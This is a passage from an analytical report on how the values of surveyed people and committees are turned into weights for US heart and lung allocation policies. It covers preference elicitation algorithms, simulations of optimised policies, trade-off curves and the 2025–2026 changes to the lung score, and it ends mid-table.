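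The respondent's ranking implies the results of many comparisons she never made. Suppose there are two goals, and she prefers profile P, which scores 0.8 and 0.6, to profile Q, which scores 0.6 and 0.8. Goal one must then matter at least as much to her as goal two. Profile R, which scores 0.28 and 0.96, is 0.52 lower than P on goal one and only 0.36 higher on goal two, so R cannot be her favourite, and the algorithm discards it without a further question. Sieving removes at least half of the remaining profiles in an average round. When only a few remain, the respondent is asked about them directly.

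For d goals and a permitted error of ε, the expected number of questions grows no faster than

d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε))

plus the questions from the first phase. No method can guarantee that accuracy with fewer than some multiple of d log(1/ε) questions. Each question has three possible answers, so a short questionnaire cannot produce enough different sets of answers to tell all the possible weights apart. For six goals and an error of 0.05, the same reasoning gives a rough minimum of 14 questions.

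These guarantees assume that people answer consistently. Zilberstein and colleagues also simulated respondents who misjudged the difference between two profiles by a random amount. When the misjudgement could be as large as 0.1, the error in the estimated weights stayed below 0.35. A rival algorithm did much worse with about as few questions. Still, an error of 0.35 allows the estimated weights to point up to 20 degrees away from the true ones, compared with about 3 degrees for the target error of 0.05.

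### The 26 respondents

The researchers sent the survey to members of academic communities. Of the 48 people who started, 26 finished. The researchers excluded the other 22, who stopped after about eight questions on average. Fourteen of the 26 had doctorates, 16 were 35 or younger, and 15 lived in the north-eastern United States. The published demographics do not include participants' experience of transplantation. Zilberstein and colleagues point out that the US has about as many large transplant centres as the survey had people who finished, but 26 academics cannot represent those centres.

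Respondents needed 39.8 questions on average, with a range from 17 to 74. The researchers then tested the fitted weights on each respondent's answers to ten more random questions. The weights predicted 75.8 per cent of these answers. Twelve of the 260 answers were "too close to call", which the weights could match only by predicting an exact tie. Without those 12, the weights predicted 80 per cent.

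Accuracy rises to 93.6 per cent if the researchers also accept wrong predictions where the two options differ by no more than 0.1 in utility. That margin is generous. For someone with the group's average weights, options A and B in the example question differ by 0.08, so the weights would count as correct whichever option that person chose, even though the screen showed 692 fewer deaths a year under option B.

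If respondents had perfectly consistent linear utilities, weights accurate to within 0.05 should predict at least roughly 95 per cent of their answers to random questions. The shortfall suggests that respondents answered inconsistently, that their values were not linear, or both. Inconsistency could explain much of the shortfall, since Boerstler and colleagues' participants would have contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time on difficult pairs of patients. Repeating some questions would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

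Zilberstein and colleagues also used language models to look for non-linear values. Thirteen respondents had explained some of their choices in writing. The researchers gave three models these explanations and the respondents' earlier answers, then had the models predict the ten test answers.

| Method | Accuracy for the 13 respondents |
|---|---|
| Fitted linear weights | 82.3% |
| Language model alone | 64.6% to 73.1% |
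| Language model that also sees the linear prediction | 72.3% to 79.2% |
| Linear prediction for clear cases, language model for close ones | 74.6% to 77.7% |

The best language model got 103 of 130 answers right, and the linear weights got 107. The explanations evidently did not help these models do better than the linear weights, though a gap of four answers is too small to show that the weights are better. This is only weak evidence that people's values are linear, because a model can fail to detect a threshold that a respondent applies. Two of the three models, GPT-5.4 mini and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, were also small.

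The linear weights did noticeably worse, at about 69 per cent, for the 13 people who wrote no explanations. The researchers suggest that those who explained their choices may have been more engaged and more consistent.

### What the weights mean

The table shows the average weights and how widely respondents differed. The last column, calculated from the ranges given earlier, shows the change in each goal that is worth as much as one extra life year per donor.

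| Goal | Mean weight | Standard deviation | Worth one life year per donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained | 0.37 | 0.17 | 1 year |
| Survival on the list | 0.28 | 0.20 | 3.9 points |
| Transplant rate | 0.12 | 0.09 | 11 points |
| Rate for hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 0.16 | 13 points |
| Rate for disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 | 15 points |
| Distance | 0.04 | 0.04 | 540 miles |

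A weight of 0.37 spread over 17 years gives 0.0218 per year, and a weight of 0.28 spread over 50 percentage points gives 0.0056 per point, so one life year per donor counts as much as about 3.9 points of survival on the list. A policy that gains one life year per donor would therefore improve the merged objective if it lowered survival on the list by three points, but not if it lowered it by five.

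Perhaps few respondents hold an exchange rate close to that one. Someone whose weight on life years is one standard deviation above the mean, and whose weight on survival is one below, would give up 20 points of survival for one life year. Someone with the opposite leanings would give up only 1.2 points. The order of the top two goals is also uncertain. With 26 respondents, the standard errors of the two means are about 0.03 and 0.04, so another sample from the same communities could easily rank survival first.

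The mean is most misleading for hard-to-match patients. No weight can be negative, so a standard deviation of 0.16 around a mean of 0.10 implies that most people were below the mean and a few were far above it. For example, 24 people with a weight of 0.05 and two with a weight of 0.65 would produce almost exactly these figures. The mean would then give hard-to-match patients twice the priority that 24 people wanted and less than a sixth of what the other two wanted. Averaging gives those two people influence in proportion to the strength of their views, which may be fair, but it hides the division from anyone who sees only the merged objective.

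The two disadvantaged groups received similar average weights per percentage point, but a point represented a different number of transplants for each group. The survey screen showed yearly totals next to each percentage. One point meant about 10 transplants a year for candidates from disadvantaged communities, but 25 for hard-to-match patients, who are a larger group. Per transplant, the average weights therefore favour disadvantaged communities by more than two to one.

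Some of the totals on the screen appear to be wrong. In the example question, option A showed 53.5 per cent survival on the list and 2,324 deaths a year, which is 46.5 per cent of all 5,000 candidates. But the survival rate covers only candidates without a transplant, and under option A 3,857 candidates receive a heart within a year. Of the remaining 1,143, about 530 would die. By the same calculation, option B would prevent about 130 more deaths than option A, not 692. Respondents who relied on the death counts may have given survival more weight than they would have with correct figures. Option A also includes more transplants than there are hearts, since its other totals imply only about 3,500 donors.

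### The clash with the public heart exercise

Life years came first in this study, but in OPTN's public exercise on hearts, medical urgency came first with 37.4 per cent of the weight and post-transplant outcomes received only 6.2 per cent. The low figure may have surprised the heart committee, whose chair warned in March 2024 that the exercise might over-emphasise post-transplant survival (OPTN, 2024).

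The two groups were very different. Most of the OPTN's respondents were hospital professionals, and clinicians who watch patients deteriorate on the waiting list might well care more about urgency than young academics do. But the general public gave post-transplant outcomes almost the same weight as the professionals did, so occupation alone probably does not explain the gap.

The questions also measured different things. Post-transplant outcomes are how well a recipient does after surgery, while life years gained are the years a recipient lives after a transplant minus the years the same person would have lived without one. Zilberstein and colleagues give the example of a patient who would live one year on the list but 11 after a transplant, a gain of ten years. A healthier candidate who would live six years without a transplant and 13 with one has the better outcome after surgery but gains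 only seven. Prioritising life years gained therefore favours the sicker patient in this case, so a person could consistently give high weight to both urgency in the OPTN exercise and life years in this study.

The OPTN exercise also covered more considerations. Children and prior living donors received a combined 38 per cent of the weight, and neither has a counterpart among the six goals. But this explains little of the disagreement, because post-transplant outcomes still receive only 10 per cent when those two attributes are left out and the other weights are scaled up to total 100 per cent.

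The ranges could greatly affect the weights. Life years varied from 5 to 22 in the study, a large difference in the benefit of a donated heart. The OPTN's respondents had to imagine the range and may have pictured a much smaller one. If the study had varied life years by only five years, and respondents had kept the same preferences and exchange rates, the weight on life years would have fallen from 0.37 to 0.15. The weight on survival on the list would have risen from 0.28 to 0.38, making it the largest by a wide margin.

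Neither set of weights is evidence that the other is wrong. Researchers could give both questionnaires to the same people to find out how much of the difference comes from the questions.

### Choosing from a fixed set of policies

Other researchers start with a fixed set of policies and ask a person only enough questions about outcomes to recommend a policy, without trying to learn the person's weights precisely. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tested this approach on the allocation of critical care beds to COVID-19 patients.

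The study used British data from April to July 2020 to simulate 25 policies, each of which scored patients by age and days spent waiting for a bed. Respondents compared the policies by total life years saved, overall survival, and the chances of survival and of getting a bed in each of six age groups. The algorithm also used two measures of inequality between age groups, which respondents did not see. Including inequality as a separate goal lets a linear utility express some concern for fairness between groups.

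The questions came from a method that Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) had developed in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* and applied to housing policies. Like the cutting phase of Zilberstein and colleagues' algorithm, it keeps track of all the weights that fit a person's answers. But it picks each question to improve the final recommendation rather than to determine the weights. It recommends the policy with the highest guaranteed utility, meaning the lowest utility it could have under any of the remaining weights.

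Each of 193 online workers answered ten questions that the method chose and ten random ones, in either order. The researchers worked out a recommended policy from each set of answers and asked the person to choose between the two. Of the 155 people who had a preference, 94 chose the policy based on the method's questions and 61, about two in five, chose the other. The method therefore did better than random questions, but the test does not show whether either policy was the person's favourite among the 25.

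Johnston and colleagues conclude that preferences were diverse, partly because 128 of the 193 respondents gave a set of answers to the method's questions that nobody else gave. Careless answers would produce the same pattern, since about 160 people would have had a unique set if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. Respondents spent an average of 6.5 minutes on the whole questionnaire, or less than 19 seconds per question, and each question showed 14 results for each of two policies.

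One advantage of this design is that every option is the simulated result of an actual rule. Johnston and colleagues point out that when researchers combine outcomes freely, they may describe a result that no policy can achieve. Zilberstein and colleagues accept this risk to obtain weights that planners can reuse when donor numbers or medical practice change, and that a computer can use to design new policies. A recommendation from a fixed set can be no better than the best policy in the set, and planners may have to repeat the exercise when the set changes.

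In *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery*, Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu (2020) proposed a similar approach for US kidney allocation. They used the official simulator to produce 20 policies, each with 22 results, such as the number of transplants by age and race and the number of deaths by sex. A policymaker would rate a few of the policies from 0 to 1, and the computer would recommend one. The aim is to minimise worst-case regret, the most utility the policymaker could lose by following the recommendation instead of choosing the best policy.

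The researchers tested the method numerically, without human respondents. They scaled regret so that, without errors, it was 1 when the policymaker rated nothing and 0 when the policymaker rated all 20 policies. Eight error-free ratings reduced worst-case regret to 0.40. With the largest errors they considered, regret started at 1.32 and eight ratings reduced it only to 0.90.

Neither study merged people's answers. Johnston and colleagues recommended a policy to each respondent separately, and Vayanos and colleagues modelled a single policymaker. A committee using either method would still have to choose one policy if its members received different recommendations.

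## Simulations of policies built to a merged objective

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged their 26 respondents' weights and had a computer build a heart allocation policy to maximize the resulting objective. In a simulation using donors and candidates from April to December 2019, the policy scored far better than current US policy. However, most of the gain comes from a single goal, and a much simpler rule achieves nearly all of it.

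### Replaying past donors and candidates

A simulator replays historical records under a different allocation rule. Donors become available and candidates join the list when they did in the records, and candidates' test results change as recorded. In the heart study, the rule being tested picks a recipient for each heart from the compatible candidates, who are adults within 1,000 nautical miles of the donor with a suitable blood type.

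The records can't show how long a patient would have lived with a heart that went to someone else, so the simulator needs predictions. *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues, 2025) describes two statistical models that provide them. One predicts how long a transplanted heart will work, based on 60,055 transplants. The other predicts how long a candidate would survive on the list, based on 120,282 cases. Subtracting the second prediction from the first gives the life years gained. Zilberstein and colleagues used models fitted to the same numbers of cases.

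Neither model is very accurate. Given two recipients, the first model correctly predicts whose transplant will last longer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model of survival on the waiting list is right for 73 per cent of pairs. It is hard to predict how long a transplanted heart will last, and Anagnostides and colleagues report that the best existing models do no better than the first model.

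### Learning from hindsight

The simplest way to try to maximise life years is a greedy rule, which gives each heart to the candidate with the largest predicted gain. *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this rule does not achieve the highest total. One patient has blood type AB and can accept a heart of any type, while another has type O and can accept only type O. A type O heart arrives first, then a type A heart. The AB patient would gain slightly more from the first heart, so the greedy rule gives it to them. The type O patient cannot use the second heart, so the total gain is 10. Giving the first heart to the type O patient and the second to the AB patient would yield 19.

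Their solution is to subtract a "potential" from each patient's predicted gain. The potential estimates how much it is worth to keep that patient available for later hearts. If u is the gain from a transplant now and P is the potential, the heart goes to the patient with the highest

Q = u − P

In the example, the AB patient needs a potential just large enough to cancel their small lead.

To find good potentials, the researchers first work out what the best allocation would have been with full knowledge of a past period. This is the set of compatible heart-patient pairs with the highest total gain in which no heart or patient appears twice. A month of records contains tens or hundreds of thousands of possible pairs, but standard software solves the problem in seconds.

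The researchers then train a neural network to imitate these choices using only what was known when each heart arrived. The network supplies the potentials, and the chance it assigns to each waiting patient is

e^Q / (sum of e^Q over all compatible patients)

Training adjusts the network to make the hindsight choices as probable as possible. The training data came from only three months, January to March 2019, so *Learning Potentials* created extra histories by shuffling when real donors and patients arrived, while keeping the course of each patient's illness unchanged.

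When life years were the only goal, the network averaged 3,302 life years a month, only slightly more than the greedy rule's 3,280. Current policy achieved 1,422 and the hindsight allocation 3,475. The researchers also tested a composite allocation score with weights optimized by computer to maximize life years. It achieved only 2,354 because it ranked patients by attributes such as urgency and waiting time instead of using predicted life years directly.

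### The heart results

For the heart study, Zilberstein and colleagues replaced life years with the merged objective and trained a new network. The table gives the simulated results. The ratio in the last row is each policy's score divided by the hindsight score.

| | Current policy | Greedy rule | Optimised policy | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
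| One-year survival on the list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| One-year transplant rate | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Rate for disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Rate for hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Score on the merged objective | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Ratio to hindsight | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

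The published weights and ranges reproduce these scores. For example, the optimised policy's 10.10 life years are 30 per cent of the way from 5 to 22, and 0.30 times the weight of 0.37 gives 0.111. The totals match only if distance subtracts 0.04 per 1,000 miles the heart travels.

The next table breaks down the optimised policy's lead by goal.

| | Lead over current policy | Lead over greedy rule |
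|---|---|---|
| Life years gained | 0.1212 | −0.0024 |
| Survival on the list | 0.0006 | 0.0000 |
| Transplant rate | 0.0042 | −0.0006 |
| Disadvantaged communities | 0.0111 | 0.0081 |
| Hard-to-match patients | 0.0017 | 0.0055 |
| Distance | −0.0048 | 0.0006 |
| Total | 0.134 | 0.011 |

Life years account for about nine-tenths of the optimised policy's lead over current policy. The greedy rule, which needs no survey and ignores the other five goals, gains slightly more life years than the optimised policy. The respondents' weights and the network add the remaining 0.011, which is worth about half a life year per heart at the merged exchange rates.

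That 0.011 comes from higher transplant rates for the two disadvantaged groups, up 5.4 points for candidates from disadvantaged communities and 3.3 points for hard-to-match patients. Under the survey screen's conversions, these increases equal about 54 and 82 more transplants a year, although some patients belong to both groups. The overall transplant rate falls slightly, so the extra hearts for these groups come from other patients. Someone who cares about equal access could reasonably think this shift matters more than a score difference of 0.011 suggests.

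These comparisons provide little evidence about whether averaging was the right way to merge the weights. The optimised policy beats current policy on every goal except distance, so anyone who gives life years at least 0.4 times as much weight as distance would prefer it. Only people who put almost no weight on the disadvantaged groups would prefer the greedy rule. Zilberstein and colleagues built a policy only for the average weights. To find out how much the merging rule matters, they would have to build policies for other weights and compare the results.

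### The ratio depends on where zero is

A ratio of 0.66 depends on an arbitrary choice of zero, so it does not show that current policy delivers two-thirds of the achievable benefit. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius is numerically twice 10 degrees Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees.

The merged objective counts survival on the list from 50 per cent, adding 0.0056 for each percentage point above that. If it counted from 0 per cent at the same rate, every policy's score would rise by 50 × 0.0056 = 0.28. The order of the policies, the gaps between their scores and all the exchange rates would stay the same, but the ratios between scores would change.

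| | Current policy | Greedy rule | Optimised policy | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, survival counted from 50% | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Ratio | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Score, survival counted from 0% | 0.588 | 0.710 | 0.721 | 0.746 |
| Ratio | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Share of the gap closed | 0% | 77% | 84% | 100% |

The last row avoids the problem by giving the share of the gap between current policy and hindsight that each rule closes, which doesn't depend on where zero is set. On this measure the optimised policy is still clearly better than current policy, but Zilberstein and colleagues' description of it as "near-optimal" seems a little generous. Distance accounts for two-thirds of the remaining gap. With full knowledge of future donors, the computer can wait for a nearby heart, so the average journey falls to 322 miles.

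Wherever zero is, the score measures fit with the average weights of 26 people from academic communities, not benefit to patients as such.

### Can the life-years figure be right?

Because life years account for most of the gain, the result depends heavily on the figure of 4.53 years for current policy. The survey's range started at 5 years, so no respondent compared outcomes that low. The figure is also hard to reconcile with median survival after a heart transplant, which Anagnostides and colleagues note is more than ten years. A gain of only 4.53 years would mean that typical recipients, many of them from the most urgent classes, could have lived roughly another five years without a new heart.

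One possible reason is that the waiting list data end when patients receive a transplant. The sickest candidates tend to receive hearts first, so there is little data on how soon they would have died without one. Unless the model's 30 patient characteristics fully capture how ill these patients were, the model will overestimate how long they would have lived without a transplant and underestimate what they gained from it.

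The monthly totals in *Learning Potentials*, which cover the same nine months, are odd too. Current policy gained the fewest life years in August (954, compared with 1,773 in October), even though August was the best month for every other policy.

The greedy rule and the optimised policy may also look better than they are, because the same predictions are used to choose the recipients and to score the result. Suppose ten candidates would each actually gain 8 years, but the predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 years. The highest of the ten predictions will average about 11 years, so a rule that picks that candidate will be scored as gaining about 3 years more than it does. Well-calibrated predictions avoid this because they stay closer to the average when the evidence is weak, but calibration is hard to check for patients who never received the hearts in question.

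Survival on the list barely changes between policies, but this may also be partly an artefact. When a simulated policy passes over someone who actually received a heart, there is no record of how that patient's illness would have progressed without it. In their 2025 simulator, Anagnostides and colleagues assume that such patients remain stable for the rest of the simulation. Many of them would be the urgent patients whom current policy puts first. If the heart study kept this assumption, it would undercount the deaths caused by a shift away from urgency.

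Hospitals also turn down most of the hearts they are offered. *Learning Potentials* assumes that they accept every offer, and the heart study's description of its simulator mentions no refusals. In the 2025 simulations, which modelled refusals, policies would have gained considerably more if hospitals had refused fewer hearts. Hospitals may also behave differently when the rules change. Anagnostides and colleagues describe allocation as a game in which hospitals, procurement organisations, clinicians and patients all respond strategically. For example, current urgency classes depend partly on the treatment a patient receives, so a doctor can raise a patient's priority by choosing a different device. A replay of 2019 can't capture how doctors would respond to a new rule.

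One basic test of a simulator is whether it reproduces what happened under the old rules. *A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany* (2026) reports such a test for 2006 to 2017, and the simulated waiting lists, transplants and age distributions closely matched the records. The researchers then simulated ending a special programme for older patients. In the simulation, younger adults' waiting times became less unequal and transplants lasted slightly longer overall, but older patients had worse access. The match with past records makes this projection more credible, but it can't show how people would behave under the new rule.

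### Mapping the trade-offs first

In *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* (2024), Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues describe an approach that needs no merged objective at the start. They worked with the OPTN's lung committee while it was choosing weights for the lung score. They calculated which combinations of outcomes were achievable and let the committee choose among them, instead of asking it for exact values.

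The researchers drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the score's six attributes. For each set, they used an official simulator to replay two years of lung allocation, from 2009 to 2011, 20 times and averaged 47 outcomes, such as deaths on the list, travel distance and gaps in transplant rates between groups. They then fitted simple formulas that predict each outcome from the weights. The formulas explained between 85 and 99 per cent of the variation in each outcome on policies held back for testing.

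With the formulas, a computer can solve problems of the following kind in seconds, where w is a set of weights, B₁(w) is the outcome to improve, and b₂, b₃ and so on are limits on the others:

minimise B₁(w), subject to B₂(w) ≤ b₂, B₃(w) ≤ b₃, …

Changing one limit step by step and re-solving the problem each time traces a curve of the best achievable trade-offs. The method can also find compromises that would not rank first under any weighted sum of the outcomes.

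For lungs, the main curve plotted the fewest achievable waiting-list deaths against median travel distance. As the weight on placement efficiency, which depends on distance, fell from 40 per cent, lungs travelled further and fewer candidates died. At a weight of about 10 per cent, the median distance was about 175 nautical miles, and lowering it further prevented few additional deaths. Curves based on transport costs and on the share of lungs that travel by air bent at about the same weight. The committee chose a weight of 10 per cent.

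At that weight, the simulation projected about 20 per cent fewer deaths on the waiting list than under the policy then in force, or 118 fewer over two years. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which maintains the official simulators, used patients from 2018 and 2019 and projected a reduction of about 40 per cent, or 175 deaths over two years. Both projections showed fewer deaths under the new policy, but the size of the benefit was uncertain, as one percentage reduction was about twice the other.

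For children, Papalexopoulos and colleagues instead set a minimum weight on being a child and calculated which other weights would be worst for children, repeating this for each minimum. Even in that worst case, a weight of about 10 per cent kept the transplant rate of the youngest children at its existing level, and the rate levelled off at weights of 15 to 20 per cent. An earlier informal analysis had suggested that children would need 30 per cent. The committee could therefore protect children's access and leave more of the score for other attributes.

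The researchers concentrated on deaths on the waiting list because survival after a transplant is harder to predict, partly because it depends on each hospital's expertise. They also warn that predictions become less reliable as a policy moves further from existing practice, and that the simulator assumes hospitals will accept offers as they did before. The difficulty of predicting survival and the distance from existing practice are both greater concerns for the heart study, which relies on predicted survival after transplants and reports a policy that more than doubles the simulated life years per heart.

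### Weights first or trade-offs first?

Choosing a point on a curve still requires a value judgement, but often a less exact one. The three policies in this table are invented.

| | Median distance (nautical miles) | Deaths on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 100 | 520 |
| Policy 2 | 175 | 450 |
| Policy 3 | 250 | 440 |

Moving from Policy 1 to Policy 2 adds about one mile for each death prevented, while moving on to Policy 3 adds 7.5 miles for each. Someone who would accept 1.2 extra miles per death prevented and someone who would accept 7 both choose Policy 2, so nobody needs to merge their weights, even though their exchange rates differ almost sixfold. If the curve had no sharp bend, they would choose different policies and the committee would have to settle the disagreement.

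Seeing the trade-offs first also shows which disagreements matter. Zilberstein and colleagues' respondents gave survival on the list the second-highest weight after comparing policies in which it ranged from 50 to 100 per cent. Among the simulated policies it ranged only from 87.3 to 87.6 per cent, which changed the merged objective by less than 0.002. If that range is realistic, many of the survey's questions concerned a choice that planners don't face. With trade-off curves in advance, the researchers could have asked more about the choices planners do face.

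People who see simulated results may also notice consequences that a questionnaire about weights would not have raised. UNOS (2023) reports that people who commented on simulated kidney policies welcomed the higher transplant rates for children but worried about how much further children's kidneys would travel. They also doubted that the simulations captured the logistics.

Committees have usually seen only a limited range of options. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues write in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (2025) that the tools for improving allocation policy have advanced little since computer simulation arrived in 1995. According to Papalexopoulos and colleagues, committees typically worked by trial and error, and developing the 2014 kidney rules took about a decade and well over 30 simulated options.

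Fixing the weights first has advantages too. It leaves an explicit record of whose values went into the policy and how much weight each person's values got, and planners can reuse the weights later. With trade-off curves, the people at the meeting make the choice. Nobody can take in 47 outcomes at once, so the analysts influence the decision by choosing which curves to draw and which limits to impose. For the main lung curve, they gave urgency and survival after transplant equal weight, as the committee had asked, and didn't allow gaps in transplant rates between blood types or height groups to grow. A different committee might have asked for something else, and members who know how their own hospital would fare can favour a point on the curve for that reason.

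Planners could combine the two methods by eliciting weights from many people, building a policy for each of several typical sets of weights, and showing everyone the simulated results before merging the weights. If the policies were nearly the same, the choice of merging rule would hardly matter. If they differed, stakeholders could see how their disagreements would affect deaths, years of life and access to transplants.

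## What happened to the weights in US lung allocation

The lung score's original weights, which drew on the 2020 public exercise, were in effect from March 2023 to May 2026. The OPTN's board then changed them through an emergency procedure, against its lung committee's advice and before the public could comment.

### The weights at the start

The table compares the score with the results of the 2020 public exercise, counting each group of respondents equally. The weights before and after the emergency change come from HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*.

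| Attribute | Public exercise, 2020 | Score from March 2023 | Score from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Post-transplant survival | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Being a child | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Biology | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Prior living donor | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 10% | 15% |

The OPTN gave prior living donors less than half the weight that the public had, and gave urgency and survival more weight than the public had. It weighted urgency and survival equally, which is close to the public's balance, whereas the lung committee's earlier answers had strongly favoured urgency. The committee had also seen simulations by then, so the public exercise may not have caused the shift.

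The survival figures are not strictly comparable because the 2020 exercise used one-year survival after a transplant, while the score uses expected five-year survival. The score still measures urgency over only one year.

An online tool also showed people more of the consequences than the questionnaire had. It let them change the weights and see how the order of candidates changed (Organ Donation Alliance, *Changes in Lung Allocation*, 2021).

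In September 2023 the OPTN made its first adjustment, changing the rating scale that converts blood type into points but not the weights. This matters most for type O patients because they can accept only type O lungs. The committee's vice chair later cited the change as a sign of how powerful rating scales can be (OPTN, 2025, minutes from 13 November). In October 2025 the committee was again working on a plan to improve access for type O candidates (OPTN, 2025, minutes from October).

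### More transplants and longer journeys

Early national and multi-centre analyses found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list under the score, according to the review article *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026). The simulations had also projected fewer deaths.

Travel distances were much longer than projected. One simulation projected a median of about 175 nautical miles with a 10 per cent weight on placement efficiency. The committee's chair reported that by November 2025 the median was 500 and the mean was between 600 and 650. The simulation used records from 2009 to 2011, so it could not reflect any later change in how far surgeons would travel. Part of the increase was intended. The chair pointed out that critically ill patients now receive offers from a wider area, while lungs for less urgent patients travel shorter distances.

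It is hard to say how much of the fall in deaths was due to the score. *Impact of the Composite Allocation Score* takes a typical approach, comparing adults who joined the list in the year or so before 9 March 2023 with those who joined in the nearly 19 months afterwards. It uses competing-risks regression, which accounts for the different ways a wait can end. Patients who receive a transplant can no longer die waiting, and a simple count of deaths on the list would miss patients whom hospitals removed because they had become too ill for surgery.

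Such a study can adjust for recorded differences between earlier and later patients, but it can't separate the score's effects from those of anything else that changed for everyone at about the same time, such as the supply of donors or the technology for preserving lungs. Every US lung candidate moved to the score on the same day, so there is no comparison group. The blood type adjustment took effect during the later period, so the "after" results cover two versions of the score.

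In November 2025, an HRSA representative similarly told the committee that the score's benefits were unclear because improvements could not be linked to it alone. The same caution applies to HRSA's own main finding about the score, which concerned lungs that went to the wrong patient.

### Lungs that skipped the list

Allocation out of sequence means giving an organ to someone other than the next candidate on the ranked list. About 15 per cent of lungs were allocated out of sequence in 2024, according to OPTN (2025) minutes from 17 November. HRSA's preliminary analysis in October 2025 found that the practice had increased and that the increase correlated with the introduction of the lung score.

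HRSA's explanation was that the score had made lungs harder to place. According to OPTN (2025) minutes from 30 October, the first 25 patients on a typical list were at about 8 transplant programmes before 2023 and about 15 afterwards. An organ procurement organisation dealing with so many programmes may go straight to one it expects to accept the lungs. In HRSA's data, lungs went out of sequence more often when more programmes appeared near the top of the list.

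Several facts did not fit this explanation well. Most out-of-sequence allocation happened early in the list, before the organisation would have had to contact many programmes. The time between the first and last electronic notifications had also fallen since 2023.

Distance doesn't affect how long hospitals have to answer, either. The first answer can take an hour and each later one half an hour, so reaching the twentieth candidate can take ten and a half hours even if all the hospitals are close together. A representative of a procurement organisation blamed deadlines set by donor families and hospitals, and programmes that accept lungs but withdraw shortly before surgery.

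HRSA also had evidence from comparing regions. Compliance had fallen in the Northeast and Midwest, where the score had changed allocation most, but not in the West, where it had changed little. This is better evidence than a national before-and-after comparison, because a nationwide cause should have lowered compliance in the West too. But it can't rule out regional causes, such as habits at a few procurement organisations. Committee members noted that a small number of these organisations were responsible for most of the cases.

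### The pause for other organs

HRSA had already acted on these concerns. In July 2025 it told the OPTN's board that it was pausing work on continuous distribution for organs other than lungs. It wanted first to make sure that new policies on out-of-sequence allocation were effective and fair. According to the OPTN's summary of the meeting (OPTN, 2025), many board members thought the pause inadvisable. One asked why HRSA had consulted the previous board about the pause but only informed the new one. HRSA replied that the previous board had not voted on it either, but had only expressed a sentiment.

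The heart committee, which had finished its public weighting exercise the year before, heard in September that the pause should last months, up to roughly a year. Its members worried about losing momentum and institutional knowledge, according to OPTN (2025). In January 2026 HRSA said the pause would last until "corrective remediation" was complete, rather than for a set period.

That work was unfinished in August 2026, when the board was still preparing to send a policy on out-of-sequence offers for public comment in September (OPTN agenda, 2026). By HRSA's test, the pause therefore still applied more than a year after it began. The heart weights from 2024 remain unused.

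### Five more points for proximity

On 16 October 2025 the board asked the lung committee to look for changes that would simplify logistics and improve compliance. It voted on 20 November, five weeks later. The committee had time to simulate only a few options, each combining a weight for placement efficiency with a rating scale that gave fewer points to distant candidates. The simulations suggested the following effects:

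| | Scale 1, 18% weight | Scale 2, 15% weight | Scale 3, 10% weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points kept between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles | Falls to 50% | Falls to 25% | Falls to 25%, after full points for the first 100 |
| Programmes in the top 25 places | 16 to 14 | 16 to 14 | 16 to 15 |
| Median journey | About 100 miles shorter | About 100 miles shorter | About 100 miles shorter |
| Deaths on the list | Roughly stable | Slight rise, within the margin of error | Clearer upward trend |

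None of these options would have reversed much of the change since 2023. The number of programmes near the top of the list had risen by about seven, and the best options would have reduced that number by two.

All 12 committee members who voted chose a fourth option, which was to leave the score alone and keep monitoring. The vice chair then asked which of the three scales they would pick if the board insisted on acting. Nine chose scale 2 with a 15 per cent weight, and three abstained. The board adopted the 15 per cent weight by 30 votes to 2, according to OPTN (2025).

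The combined weight of the other attributes had to fall from 90 to 85 per cent of the score, so the board multiplied each of their weights by 85/90, or about 0.944. Urgency and survival each fell from 25 to 23.6 per cent, and priority for children fell from 20 to 18.9 per cent.

A proportional cut keeps the ratios among those attributes the same, so urgency still counts five times as much as prior living donation. But all of them now count for less relative to proximity. Urgency had 2.5 times the weight of placement efficiency before the change and has 1.6 times its weight now.

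The board could have taken the five points from elsewhere. One person at a committee meeting suggested taking them all from post-transplant survival, which would probably not have affected deaths on the waiting list. Neeraj Sinha, who worked at an OPTN member institution but commented in a personal capacity, thought that priority for children was the logical source of any further increase. A proportional cut is also a decision about who should give up priority, even though it may look neutral.

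### The scale mattered more than the weight

The amendment also replaced the two distance scales with one. The board's discussion suggests that this is the committee's scale 2, which would affect distant patients more than the new weight does.

Under the old scales, a candidate 1,000 nautical miles from the donor hospital received about 70 per cent of the 10 efficiency points, about 3 fewer than a candidate next to the hospital. Under Scale 2, the distant candidate receives only 25 per cent of 15 points, 11.25 fewer than the nearby candidate.

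Suppose the distant candidate is sicker, with an urgency rating 0.3 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two are otherwise identical.

| | Points lost to distance | Points gained from urgency | Who ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% weight, old scales | 3.0 | 7.5 | The sicker candidate |
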